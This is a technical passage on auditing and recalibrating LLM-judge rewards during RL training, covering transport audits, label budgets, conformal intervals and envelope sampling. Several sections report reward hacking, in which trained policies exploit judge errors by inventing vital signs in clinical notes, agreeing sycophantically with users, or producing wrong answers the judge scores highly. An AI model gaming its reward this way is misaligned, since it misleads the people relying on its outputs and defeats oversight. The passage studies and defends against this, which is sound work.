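Landesberg and Narayan, in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe a simple way to make this comparison, the transport audit. It rests on the residual, which is an output's reference label minus its calibrated score, y − g(s). For any policy μ,

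E_μ[y] = E_μ[g(s)] + E_μ[y − g(s)]

The average quality of a policy's outputs equals their average calibrated score plus their average residual. This is true for every policy and every map, since the right-hand side just adds and subtracts the same score. So the average calibrated score is correct exactly when the average residual is zero, and a small labelled sample is enough to test that:

1. Draw a random sample of the current policy's responses.
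2. Score them with the judge and apply the existing map.
3. Collect reference labels for the same responses.
4. Average the residuals, and divide by the standard error (their standard deviation over √n).
5. If the result lies between −1.96 and +1.96, keep the map. Otherwise refit it, or refuse to report how good the policy is in absolute terms.

Suppose 126 responses have an average calibrated score of 0.64 and an average label of 0.52, and the residuals (label minus score) have a standard deviation of 0.4. The average residual is −0.12 with a standard error of 0.036, which gives a ratio of −3.4, so the map fails. The 95% interval for its average error runs from −0.19 to −0.05.

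The developer can also use these labels to estimate the policy's quality. They score a large unlabelled sample of the policy's outputs, then add the labelled sample's average residual (label minus calibrated score) to the unlabelled sample's average calibrated score. This estimate stays accurate under any shift because the labels come from the policy being evaluated. In Lee, Zeng and colleagues' simulation, a similar estimate went wrong because its labels came from a different set of outputs.

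The map can fail an audit because training made it inaccurate or because it was poorly fit from the start, especially if the fit used few labels. Auditing some held-out outputs of the base policy first makes it possible to tell these causes apart.

### A benchmark with one deliberately bad policy

Landesberg and Narayan tried the audit on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, and the reference was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per response. They fitted the map on responses from Llama 3.3 70B and then audited four other policies.

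| Policy | Difference from the base policy | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | Same model and prompt, new random seed | Passed |
| Premium | Larger model, Llama 3.1 405B | Passed |
| Prompt-engineered | Same model, different system prompt | Passed |
| Unhelpful | Deliberately poor and confusing responses | Failed, average residual −0.31 |

The calibrated judge rated the unhelpful responses 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The unhelpful policy still ranked last, so the researchers withheld only its absolute score.

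Fewer than 20 labels would usually reveal an error of 0.31 when the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, even at the stricter significance threshold used to account for running four tests. The benchmark is less informative about small errors. It also includes no policy trained against the judge, and such training concentrates outputs where the judge is wrong.

The reference in this benchmark was another language model. If GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5 overrate the same responses, the residuals stay near zero and the audit passes. Liu, Yu and colleagues' gold judge gave high scores to refusals that cited an invented rule, so an audit against it would have passed a calibration map that overrated those refusals too.

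In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged its own code on programming problems, with unit tests as the reference. The average residual was −0.065 (p = 0.006). Landesberg and Narayan conclude that a model should not judge its own outputs without an audit. Their conclusion applies to training recipes such as DeepSeek-V4's, in which the policy is also the judge.

A third experiment used a real judge and 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena responses. Response A was better in about half the pairs, and the researchers varied this base rate in the labelled set. When it was 30%, the calibrated estimate of A's true share was 0.14 too low, and when it was 70%, the estimate was 0.14 too high. The error-rate correction stayed within 0.007 of the true share on average. But when the labelled set matched the test set, the calibrated estimate was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.032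 for the correction. An audit with about 65 labels from the test set would usually have caught an error of 0.14.

Errors of this kind also distort comparisons between policies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one calibration for several models can make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence. A developer who plots the average calibrated score over a training run is comparing checkpoints this way, so the curve may rise because the calibration map increasingly overestimates quality.

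### How many labels an audit needs

To detect an average error of δ in 80% of audits, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer needs about

n = 7.85 · σ² / δ²

labels, where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With σ = 0.4, that is about 126 labels for an error of 0.1 and about 500 for an error of 0.05. Halving the error to be found quadruples the number of labels.

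| Labels | Error found 80% of the time, σ = 0.4 | Error found 80% of the time, σ = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

*Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends 50 to 200 labels per policy. With 50 labels and σ = 0.4, an audit misses a true error of 0.1 in 58% of cases, so a pass on so few labels is weak evidence that the map is right. A safer rule is to choose a tolerance beforehand and keep the map only if the whole confidence interval for the average residual lies within it. Even if 126 labels give an average residual of zero, the interval runs from −0.07 to +0.07.

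The spread σ depends on the judge. When labels are 0 or 1 and the map is calibrated, σ² is the average of g(s) · (1 − g(s)). A judge whose calibrated score is always 0.5 has a σ of 0.5, while one whose calibrated score is always either 0.05 or 0.95 has a σ of 0.22. The second judge is more informative and needs about a fifth as many audit labels.

Auditing repeatedly during a run requires more labels per audit. If each audit uses the 5% threshold, ten audits of a calibration map that is still correct have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% keeps the overall false alarm risk near 5%, but raises the number of labels needed to find an error of 0.1 from 126 to 213 per audit.

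The number of prompts the labels cover also matters. Responses to the same prompt tend to have similar residuals, because the judge makes consistent errors on some prompts. With m responses per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their residuals, the required number of labels grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. At m = 8 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.1, so 126 labels become about 390. To estimate the average error on a fixed labeling budget, it is best to label one response from each of many prompts.

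### Errors that the average hides

In Dandapanthula and colleagues' model, a failure affects 1% of outputs. A random sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of missing such a failure, and it takes about 300 labels to have a 95% chance of including one example. One bad output also barely changes the average. The average error in that model before training is 0.02, which takes about 3,100 labels to detect at σ = 0.4.

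The average residual can also be zero because errors cancel, for example when the map rates high-scoring outputs too high and low-scoring outputs too low. Landesberg and Narayan therefore suggest splitting the audit sample into tenths by score and testing each tenth separately. With 126 labels, each tenth has about 13, which is only enough to detect errors of about 0.3 or more.

Labels are more useful when concentrated in the highest-scoring bins, though, because training favours the highest scores. Suppose all the bad outputs, 1% of the total, are among the 5% with the highest scores. One in five outputs in that group is bad, so 14 labels there have a 95% chance of including at least one. The developer can still estimate the overall average residual by weighting each group by its share of all outputs. If the top tenth has an average residual of −0.30 and the rest +0.02, the overall average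 is 0.1 · (−0.30) + 0.9 · 0.02 = −0.012. The ordinary audit would pass this map despite its large error among the outputs that training favours.

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so when every response to a prompt is bad, it still reinforces the ones that scored highest, even if they scored only 0.4. Some of the extra labels should therefore go to the highest-scoring response to each prompt, not only to the responses with the top scores overall.

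Without collecting new labels, the developer can check what share of the current policy's raw scores lies outside the range that the original labels covered. *Causal Judge Evaluation* treats a share above 5% as a warning sign.

The audit's most basic problem for GRPO training is that it tests the average score, which GRPO subtracts out. If every calibrated score is 0.12 too high, the audit fails but the advantages are correct. Suppose instead that half the responses to a prompt deserve 0.8 but score 0.5, and the other half deserve 0.4 but score 0.7. The residuals of +0.3 and −0.3 average to zero, so the audit passes, but GRPO trains the policy toward the worse responses.

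To test what GRPO uses, a developer can label several responses to each audited prompt and measure how label differences follow score differences:

slope = Σ (y_i − ȳ)(g_i − ḡ) / Σ (g_i − ḡ)²

Here ȳ and ḡ are the averages for the response's prompt, and the sums run over all labelled responses. If the slope is 1, the score differences have the right size on average. A slope between 0 and 1 indicates that the map exaggerates the differences, and a negative slope indicates that it gives worse responses higher rewards. In the example above, the slope is −2. This check follows from the GRPO formula and isn't part of Landesberg and Narayan's audit, which they designed for evaluating policies. It is closely related to the within-prompt correlation that Landesberg measured in the best-of-N study. The check requires several labelled responses per prompt, which makes the average less precise, so a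 developer who wants to estimate both the slope and the average has to divide the labelling budget.

### A run with a label for every output

Agnihotri and Kapoor could audit every output of a training run because maths problems have answer keys. They call their method RLCDR (reinforcement learning from calibrated decision rewards). Their preferred judge, the "decision model", has an additional trained component that turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the options it is given. They compare it with a "softmax judge", which uses next-word probabilities from the same backbone.

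The researchers corrected each judge with Platt scaling, fitting a curve to the log-odds of the raw probability on 1,024 labelled answers to maths problems. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude-3-Haiku wrote the answers, and none came from the policy. The two judges' curves, which were frozen before training, differ a lot.

| Judge | a | b | Raw 0.5 becomes | Raw 0.9 becomes | Raw 0.99 becomes |
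|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | 1.04 | −0.56 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Softmax judge | 0.72 | −0.80 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 GRPO steps and generated 8 responses to each of 32 prompts per step. Every run recorded whether each response matched the answer key, but only one control run used the match as its reward. Another control run used random rewards.

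| Measure | Decision model | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE over 25,600 training responses | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Ranks the only correct answer in a group of 8 first | 59.3% | 52.3% |
| Policy's test accuracy after training | 76.8% | 75.5% |

If the policy had learned to exploit the decision model, the average reward should have climbed relative to accuracy during the run, but it didn't. The policy's answers to the test problems grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average, but they grew about as much, to 1,049 tokens, when the answer key was the reward. So longer answers seem to help on the task itself rather than exploit the judge.

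This map would often have failed an ordinary audit. The Brier score implies residuals with a standard deviation of about 0.27, so about 235 labels would usually reveal an average error of 0.05. Still, the policy trained on the map did as well as the policy trained on the answer key, which reached 76.9%. Training on random rewards led to 72.8%, close to the 72.2% before training, so the gain came from the judge's scores and not from RL itself.

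The decision model's policy finished 1.3 points ahead of the softmax judge's, which is too small a lead to show which judge trains the better policy. Halfway through training, the softmax judge's policy was ahead, 74.8% to 73.9%. Two evaluations of the same checkpoint gave 74.85% and 73.90%, so evaluation noise alone can produce most of a 1.3-point difference.

**The map overestimated accuracy on hard problems.** A second experiment used 1,758 problems that the base policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. It ran for 50 steps, with a reward that included partial credit for how far an answer got before its first error. The average score was 0.28, while true accuracy was 17%, and the ECE was 0.11. The judge still ranked correct answers above wrong ones well (AUROC 0.89). The policy reached 74.1% on the test set, compared with 75.3% when the answer key was the reward, but one run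 of each is too few to establish such a small difference.

In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run, the share of wrong answers that the judge marked correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout training, whereas in Zhou's experiment it rose from 65% to 91%. One possible reason is that Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was much larger than the policy, while Zhou's policy learned from the verdicts of its own base model. The runs also differ in training method and length, so the judge's size may not explain the difference.

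The study has limits. The researchers trained one policy per reward, with a single random seed, a 1.7-billion-parameter model and only maths problems. They work at FuturixAI, which built the decision model. They haven't compared that model with a judge that writes a critique before scoring. The abstract describes calibration with about a hundred labels, but the training runs used a calibration fitted on 1,024.

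### Could the base rate explain both errors?

The map was too strict on the ordinary problems and too generous on the hard ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the error on hard problems to the unusually high share of wrong answers. The same mechanism, a change in the base rate, could also explain the error on ordinary problems. They did not test this explanation, which is an inference from their published figures.

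In the answers used to fit the map, 36% were correct, and Platt scaling makes the average calibrated score equal to the average label on the fitting data. Suppose the judge's scores for right answers keep their distribution, and so do its scores for wrong answers. If the share of right answers changes to θ, the average calibrated score becomes

0.36 + D · (θ − 0.36)

where D is the average score of right answers minus that of wrong ones. An imperfect judge has a D below 1, so its average score changes less than the policy's accuracy. The scores are too low when the policy is right more than 36% of the time and too high when it is right less often. Both errors went in the predicted direction, since the policy was right about three quarters of the time on ordinary problems and 17% of the time on hard ones.

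The size of the error on the hard problems also fits. An average of 0.28 at θ = 0.17 requires D = 0.42. The decision model's AUROC was 0.877 on the maths answers from the four other models. A judge with that AUROC and normally distributed log-odds would have a D of about 0.42.

On the ordinary problems, a base-rate shift alone would produce a larger error than the one measured. With D = 0.42, an accuracy of 75% would give an average score of 0.52, which is 0.23 too low, but the measured shortfall was about 0.05. The judge must have separated right from wrong answers better there than in the fitting data, as its AUROC of 0.956 on the policy's answers suggests. So a base-rate shift may explain nearly all of the other error, while on the ordinary problems a change in the judge's error rates offset most of the shift's effect.

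A quick way to test this is to lower b in the map for hard problems by 1.01. The log-odds formula for a new base rate gives this shift as the difference between the log-odds of 0.36 and 0.17. If the ECE on the logged responses then falls close to zero, the base rate was the cause. Otherwise, the judge's error rates must have changed too.

### Moving the map to other subjects

Agnihotri and Kapoor also applied the maths map to four other subjects without refitting it. Each subject had 1,024 answers, again written by other models. The table gives the ECE before and after applying the map.

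| Subject | Correct answers | Decision model | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (used for the fit) | 36% | 0.084 → 0.048 | 0.133 → 0.062 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 48% | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 50% | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 39% | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 60% | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

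The map helped the decision model in every subject but hurt the softmax judge in all four new ones. The decision model's curve mostly lowers scores and hardly changes their spread, which corrects general overconfidence. The softmax judge's curve also narrows their spread, and the right amount of narrowing apparently depends on the subject.

Programming was the worst case for the decision model. It gave nearly half the answers a raw score above 0.9, and only 74% of those were correct. A change in the base rate can't explain this, because a higher share of answers was correct in programming than in maths, which should have made the map too strict. The researchers suggest that a judge can't spot every bug by reading code without running it.

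Refitting the map on 100 labelled programming answers lowered the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090, and it helped in 19 of 20 random splits of the data. On GPQA, refitting on 100 labels lowered the ECE from 0.088 to 0.075. The researchers also recommend refitting for hard maths problems, but they haven't tried it yet. Refitting two parameters corrects the level and spread of the scores, but it can't help the judge identify which programs contain bugs.

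### Why a low ECE can mislead

The constant judge, with its ECE of zero, is an extreme case, but even between two informative judges, the one with the lower ECE can be the worse reward.

ECE includes error in the average reward, which matters little in GRPO. ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of the average residual, because the weighted gaps in the bins add up to that residual before absolute values are taken. The decision model's average reward was 0.04 to 0.06 too low, which accounts for most of its ECE of 0.074. The softmax judge's was 0.09 to 0.13 too low, and its ECE was 0.141. This shortfall could therefore explain nearly all of the difference in ECE between the two judges. A shortfall that was equal for all responses to a prompt would cancel out of the advantages. The softmax judge mainly undervalued correct answers, which shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers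 and makes updates smaller but leaves their direction largely intact.

ECE is also biased upwards in small samples. Even a perfectly calibrated judge has gaps between average score and average label in each bin by chance, and ECE takes their absolute values, so they don't cancel. With ten equally full bins and σ = 0.4, the expected ECE of a perfect judge is about 0.10 on 100 labels and 0.03 on 1,024. An ECE of 0.10 on 100 labels is therefore no evidence of miscalibration in this case. The average residual doesn't have this bias, because positive and negative errors cancel.

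Comparing the Brier scores (0.077 and 0.106) and the two judges' rankings within groups is more informative. In groups with one correct answer out of eight, the decision model also gave that answer 47% more of the advantage. But such differences affect only the 43% of groups with both right and wrong answers.

### Intervals that adjust to the shift

Each audit needs new labels. Conformal prediction is meant to get more use out of old labels by putting an interval around each score. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies this method to LLM judges. The usual procedure computes the absolute error |y − g(s)| for each labelled output, finds the value τ that 90% of the errors don't exceed, and reports g(s) ± τ for each new output. With a small adjustment for the sample size, the interval contains the reference label at least 90% of the time if the new outputs come from the same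 distribution as the labelled ones.

Under policy distribution shift, the labelled outputs no longer represent the current policy's outputs. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by weighting each labelled output by its density ratio, which is how common such outputs are now relative to before. Suppose the labelled set has 95 long answers with an error of 0.1 each and 5 short answers with an error of 0.6 each, which gives an interval of ±0.1. If training then makes half of the policy's answers short, each labelled short answer gets a weight of 10 and each long one a weight of 0.53. Errors of 0.1 now make up half the total weight, so the interval widens to ±0.6. *CS-WCP* (2026) states that the coverage guarantee still holds if the density ratio is known exactly.

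In practice, a developer has to estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones. This method can fail for text. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested it on models that filter harmful content. For three of them, the classifier separated old and new texts perfectly, so every labelled text got the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect. The paper attributes this to the large number of text features relative to the number of examples.

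*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (ICML 2026 workshop) proposes a way around this. Its method, Robust Weighted Conformal Inference (RoWCI), reduces each prompt and response to a small structured summary of features that explain the judge's errors, then estimates the density ratio only for these summaries. In the paper's experiments, RoWCI's coverage was closer to the target than that of other methods when the model, policy or topic changed.

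*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) applies this to RL. It labels outputs of the initial policy once. At every training step, it generates fresh outputs on a separate set of prompts, has the judge summarize them, and retrains the classifier to update the weights, without new labels. On a synthetic task with a small policy (GPT-2), the intervals contained the true reward about 93% of the time over the whole run, against a target of 90%, but they were wide, with an average width of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

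The intervals also change the advantages. For responses i and j with interval midpoints c and half-widths h, the method computes

A_i = (1/G) · Σ_{j≠i} [λ / (h_i + h_j + λ)] · (c_i − c_j)

The weighted formula gives less weight to comparisons between uncertain scores, and λ sets how much less. When all intervals shrink to points, the advantage reduces to the score minus the group mean. The weighting can change the sign of an advantage. In one group of eight, a correct response with a wide interval had a midpoint of 0.738, and the group mean was 0.740. Its advantage was about −0.002 using the midpoints alone and about +0.003 using the weighted formula, both very small.

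In their main experiment, Lee, Noh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with 1,024 labelled maths prompts and 1,024 unlabelled prompts on other subjects. It averaged 56.6% on three benchmarks outside maths, compared with 52.9% for the next-best method and 57.8% for training with labels for every prompt. These results don't show how much the reweighting contributed, because the other methods also differ in how they turn scores into advantages.

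Reweighting assumes that outputs with the same summary keep the same average label. This allows for a policy that produces familiar kinds of output in new proportions, but a change in the base rate would break the assumption if the summary were just the judge's verdict, "good" or "bad". A more detailed summary reduces this problem.

The assumption fails completely if the policy learns to write wrong answers that the judge summarizes the same way as right ones. If the summary records only features such as brevity and clean layout, which the wrong answers in Zhou's experiment had, reweighting treats the new wrong answers as more answers of a familiar kind and gives them narrow intervals around scores that are too high. A transport audit can detect this because it uses labels for the new answers.

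## Recalibrating during training

A developer whose calibration map has failed an audit has to decide what to change, when to change it, and which outputs to label. The choice of outputs affects cost the most, because labels are far more expensive than refitting.

### What to change

Refitting the map takes less work than the other fixes, and 100 new labels were enough to improve Agnihotri and Kapoor's map on programming and science answers. But new labels only help if the fit gives them enough weight. Suppose 1,000 old labels for outputs with a raw score of 0.9 average 0.9, while 100 new ones average 0.5. Fitting all 1,100 labels together gives g(0.9) = 0.86, which is far too high for the current policy. Fitting only the new labels gives an estimate that is right on average, but its standard error is about 0.05 if the labels are 0 or 1.

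Rewriting the judge's rubric may separate a good response from an exploit with the same score, which no calibration map can do. One new instruction, such as giving no credit for invented vital signs, applies to many outputs, so a rewrite can work from very few labels. But a new rubric changes the scores, so the old map no longer applies. The developer has to score the labelled outputs again and refit the map, which takes computation but no new labels.

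Retraining the judge's weights allows the largest changes and usually needs the most data. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) fitted their reward models to about 278,000 labelled pairs. Keeping the existing reward and training a small network to add a correction to it takes fewer resources. Unlike a calibration map, the network takes the output itself as input, so it can lower one score of 0.9 and leave another unchanged.

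### When to refit

A developer can refit on a fixed schedule, after a failed audit, or between training runs. Ackermann and colleagues compared refitting every 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training samples, and found that the longest interval gave the best final quality and better quality for the same drift from the starting policy.

The researchers suspect that the value function, a network that predicts how much reward the policy will earn, makes frequent refits a problem. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm in most of their experiments, computes advantages from these predictions. After a refit, the value function still predicts the old reward, so the researchers reset it along with the optimizer's running averages. The advantages are then poor until the new value function has learned. GRPO uses the group mean instead of a value function, so it may tolerate more frequent refits,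 but they didn't test this.

Refitting only after a failed audit avoids unnecessary refits, and the audit's labels can be used in the new fit. The refitted map will then look accurate on those labels whether or not it is accurate in general, so checking it requires new labels.

Subasic and colleagues' benchmark also compared rules for deciding when to stop collecting labelled outputs that arrive in a stream. Stopping after a fixed 100 or 200 labels worked better than using adaptive drift detectors, which monitor the stream for changes. This suggests that 100 to 200 labels are enough for a stable stream. But the benchmark's data did not drift, so the result can't show whether a detector would help when a policy is changing.

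### Which outputs to label

The base policy's outputs are easy to collect, but they contain few examples of the rare errors that training makes more common. The current policy's outputs contain many examples only after training has already rewarded those errors. A developer can collect examples earlier by training a disposable copy of the policy on the uncorrected judge and labelling the copy's outputs, since these are the outputs the judge would favour without intervention.

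Dandapanthula and colleagues point out that recalibrating on labeled outputs from the policy being trained can also fail. If the judge overrates rare outputs, the policy learns to produce many of them, and labeling them reveals the error. If the judge underrates good, typical outputs, the policy stops producing them, so nobody labels them and the error remains. Labeling samples from the base policy would reveal the underrated outputs but miss the overrated ones.

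### How envelope sampling works

Envelope sampling is the researchers' method for covering both cases. It starts from a bound on regret, which is how much worse the trained policy is than the best possible one under the KL-penalized objective, J. Write h for the true reward, r for the recalibrated reward, and π_h and π_r for the policies that training on each would produce. If the labelled outputs come from a distribution ρ, then

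J(π_h) − J(π_r) ≤ (β/2) · C · Var_ρ(h − r)

Var_ρ(h − r) is the recalibration error, the variance of the remaining mistakes on outputs drawn from ρ. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a trained policy to its probability under ρ. The maximum is over all outputs and all policies that training could produce from a blend (1 − t)·r + t·h of the two rewards, with t between 0 and 1.

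The proof has three steps:

1. The regret equals KL(π_r ‖ π_h) / β.
2. This KL divergence equals β² · ∫ (1 − t) · Var_t(h − r) dt, where Var_t is the variance under the policy trained on the blend at t.
3. No output is more than C times as common under a blend policy as under ρ, so each Var_t is at most C · Var_ρ(h − r). The integral of (1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/2, which gives the bound.

The bound depends on the variance of the error, so an error that is the same for every output adds nothing to it, just as a constant offset cancels out of GRPO's advantages.

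The earlier model of a judge that overrates a bad 1% of outputs shows why coverage matters. The variance of the judge's error on the base policy's outputs is only 0.04, but training at β = 5 makes the bad outputs 60 times as common. C is therefore 60 for labels from the base policy, and the bound is 2.5 × 60 × 0.04, or about 6, compared with an actual regret of about 1.0. If half the labelled outputs were bad, C would be at most 2, and a remaining error variance of 0.04 would limit the regret to 0.2.

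A developer can't compute C because it depends on h, which is unknown. The researchers therefore consider a class of rewards, any of which might be the true one. For each output x, they find top(x), the highest probability that any policy trained on a reward in the class would give x. Dividing these values by their sum, Z, gives the envelope distribution.

The envelope has the smallest worst-case coverage factor of any distribution, which follows from a 1987 theorem by Yuri Shtarkov. For any distribution ρ, the worst-case factor is the largest value of top(x)/ρ(x). That maximum is at least the ratio's average under ρ, which is Z, so no ρ can have a factor below Z. The envelope's ratio is exactly Z for every output, so its factor is Z.

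The class contains the judge's score plus any correction that stays within two limits. M limits the correction's standard deviation on the outputs of the disposable copy, and S limits the gap between its largest and smallest values. Let p be the probability that the copy gives to x. Then

top(x) = p / (p + (1 − p) · exp(−β · σ(p))), where σ(p) = min{M / √(p(1 − p)), S}

The formula needs only p, which the developer can read from the copy's own token probabilities. The guarantee holds only if the class contains the true reward, and the researchers concede this usually can't be verified. In practice, they suggest setting M near the typical gap between the judge's scores and the labels on the copy's outputs.

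Rejection sampling draws outputs from the copy and keeps each one with probability exp(−βS) · top(x)/p. Suppose β = 2, M is large enough not to matter, and the copy produces three outputs with probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%.

| Probability under the copy | Kept, S = 1 | Share of labelled outputs, S = 1 | Kept, S = 3 | Share of labelled outputs, S = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 18% | 54% | 0.4% | 36% |
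| 29% | 35% | 43% | 0.8% | 36% |
| 1% | 94% | 4% | 20% | 29% |

A larger S spreads the labels more evenly but discards more samples. With S = 1 the developer keeps 24% of the copy's outputs, and with S = 3 only 0.7%. In one of the researchers' simulations, rejection sampling would have needed about 240,000 outputs for each one kept.

**A bonus reward** avoids this waste. The developer trains the base policy on the judge's score plus

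b(x) = (1/β) · log(top(x)/p)

and the resulting policy samples from the envelope directly. At S = 1, the bonus in the example is 0.97 for the 1% output and 0.15 for the 70% output. The researchers tried this on small problems where they could calculate the exact envelope. An optimizer that uses natural gradients came within a tight tolerance in all 1,458 runs. Adam, the usual choice for language models, did so in only 270 of 486 runs at β = 6, even with exact gradients. Nobody has yet shown that the bonus works for a full language model.

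### How many labels it saves

The researchers count labels for a strict repair rule, which replaces the judge's score with the true one only on outputs that have been labelled. A label for one bad output doesn't correct any other. With K kinds of bad output that together make up a share ε of the base policy's outputs, they prove results for a confidence level of 1 − δ. For 100 kinds, a total share of 1% and 95% confidence, the numbers are:

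| Source of labels | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | Fails up to (K / 2ε) · log(K / (8 · log(1/δ))) labels | Fails up to about 7,140 |
| Envelope | Succeeds from 2(K + 1) · log(K/δ) labels | Succeeds from about 1,540 |
| Any distribution | Fails up to (K/2) · log(K / (8 · log(1/δ))) labels | Fails up to about 71 |

Failing here means that, with at least 95% probability, at least 12 of the 100 kinds remain unlabelled. At β = 5, those 12 alone would make up about 15% of the trained policy's outputs. But with 7,140 labels from the base policy, about 49 kinds remain unlabelled on average, and bad outputs make up roughly 42% of the trained policy's outputs.

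The table understates the envelope's advantage, because 7,140 labels is only the point up to which the base policy provably fails. The base policy needs about 76,000 labels for a 95% chance of labelling every kind at least once, roughly 50 times as many as the envelope needs.

These counts apply when the correction can't generalize. In the same model, every bad output has the same score, so a calibration map fitted on a single labelled bad output would lower the reward for all of them. A rewritten rubric could generalize similarly. The savings are largest when the judge makes many unrelated mistakes.

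### The clinical-note and sycophancy experiments

In the clinical-note experiment, a rubric revised on eight base-policy notes failed to stop invented vital signs. The researchers also tested a rubric revised on eight notes from the envelope. The judge, Qwen3-8B, graded nine parts of each note for completeness, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's rubric. The labels came from GPT-5.6 Terra instead of physicians. The researchers then used DPO to train the note writer, Qwen3-4B, on each revised judge.

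The envelope labels exposed the judge's main flaw. In one visit the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and other invented values. The original judge gave the note full marks, while GPT-5.6 Terra rated it 0.5. After seeing such notes, the rewriter set the score to zero for any invented vital sign, whereas the rubrics based on ordinary notes only capped or reduced it.

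| After 128 training updates | Untrained policy | Labels from the base policy | Labels from the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Completeness according to the original judge | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The 95% interval for the quality difference between the trained policies is 0.049 to 0.150. The size of the fabrication effect is less certain, because one of the three runs with base-policy labels produced 26 of the 38 notes with several invented vital signs. In an earlier version with older models and a single run, 17.4% of notes under base-policy labels and 0.2% under envelope labels had at least three invented vital signs.

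Envelope sampling prevented most of the harm from training on the judge, but it improved quality over the untrained policy by only 0.007, which is well within the noise. Training used a fixed set of notes from the base policy, so the policy never received a reward for anything it wrote during training. A longer run of GRPO could expose flaws that this test could not.

The sycophancy experiment isolates the effect of the labels, because the researchers calculated the trained policy from the exponential formula. Training on the uncorrected judge, which rewarded agreement with the user, raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Recalibrating the judge with 256 labels from the base policy still left the error rate at 33.5%, while using 256 from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%, lower than before training. Few of the base policy's labels were for the wrong answers that the judge overrated, compared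 with half of the envelope's. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base policy.

### Comparison with iterated RLHF

The usual defence against reward hacking is iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In each round, people compare the latest policy's outputs, and the developer retrains the reward model on those comparisons, then the policy. One round amounts to labelling outputs from a policy optimized for the uncorrected judge, so the researchers tested that labelling against the envelope.

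In the clinical task, the simpler method did at least as well. These are the results after 64 updates:

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs, of 192 | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.589 | 29 | 6.72 |
| Policy optimized for the uncorrected judge | 0.680 | 1 | 3.56 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 | 4.62 |

The researchers set S so that rejection sampling kept about 80% of the optimized policy's notes, which made the two sources nearly the same. Of the 24 notes labelled over three runs, 17 were identical. In the sycophancy task, where the envelope differed more, its error rate after 256 labels was 2.1%, compared with 4.8%.

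Labels from the envelope have a clear advantage over labels from the optimized policy when the judge overrates several outputs by different amounts. In a simulation at β = 2, four bad outputs had true values of −1 but judge scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The optimized policy almost always produced the one scored 8, so its labels corrected only that error and most of the regret remained. Labels from the envelope removed nearly all of the regret.

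The same example shows how a policy moves on to the judge's next error. If each of the four bad outputs starts at 0.25%, the exponential formula gives these shares after each repair:

| Errors repaired | Bad output that benefits most | Its share after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | The one scored 8 | 99.7% |
| The worst | The one scored 5 | 96% |
| The two worst | The one scored 3 | 49% |
| The three worst | The one scored 1.5 | 5% |

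After a developer repaired the largest error, a new one nearly as common would appear. Iterated RLHF could repair one error per round here, so it would need four rounds of labels and training to match one round of envelope labels. But in the clinical task, a single kind of error dominated and one round was enough. The researchers didn't run several rounds on a language model, so the comparison with full iterated RLHF is untested.

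### Reweighting old labels

Off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), the method that Ackermann and colleagues introduced, uses no new labels. It retrains the reward model on the original comparisons but counts each one according to how likely the current policy is to produce the two responses:

w = [μ(a) · μ(b)] / [π(a) · π(b)]

Here π is the base policy, μ is the current one, and a and b are the two responses. If the current policy is twice as likely as the base policy to produce each response, the pair counts four times as much. Developers control both policies, so they can calculate these probabilities exactly instead of estimating them with a classifier.

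With unlimited data, reweighting gives the best reward model for the current policy's outputs. With limited data, a few pairs can get very large weights and dominate the fit. The researchers prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight, W, and has a sampling term that shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. At W = 10, a developer needs 100 times as many labels to keep that term the same as at W = 1. Reweighting also can't teach the reward model to detect an error that no labelled response contains.

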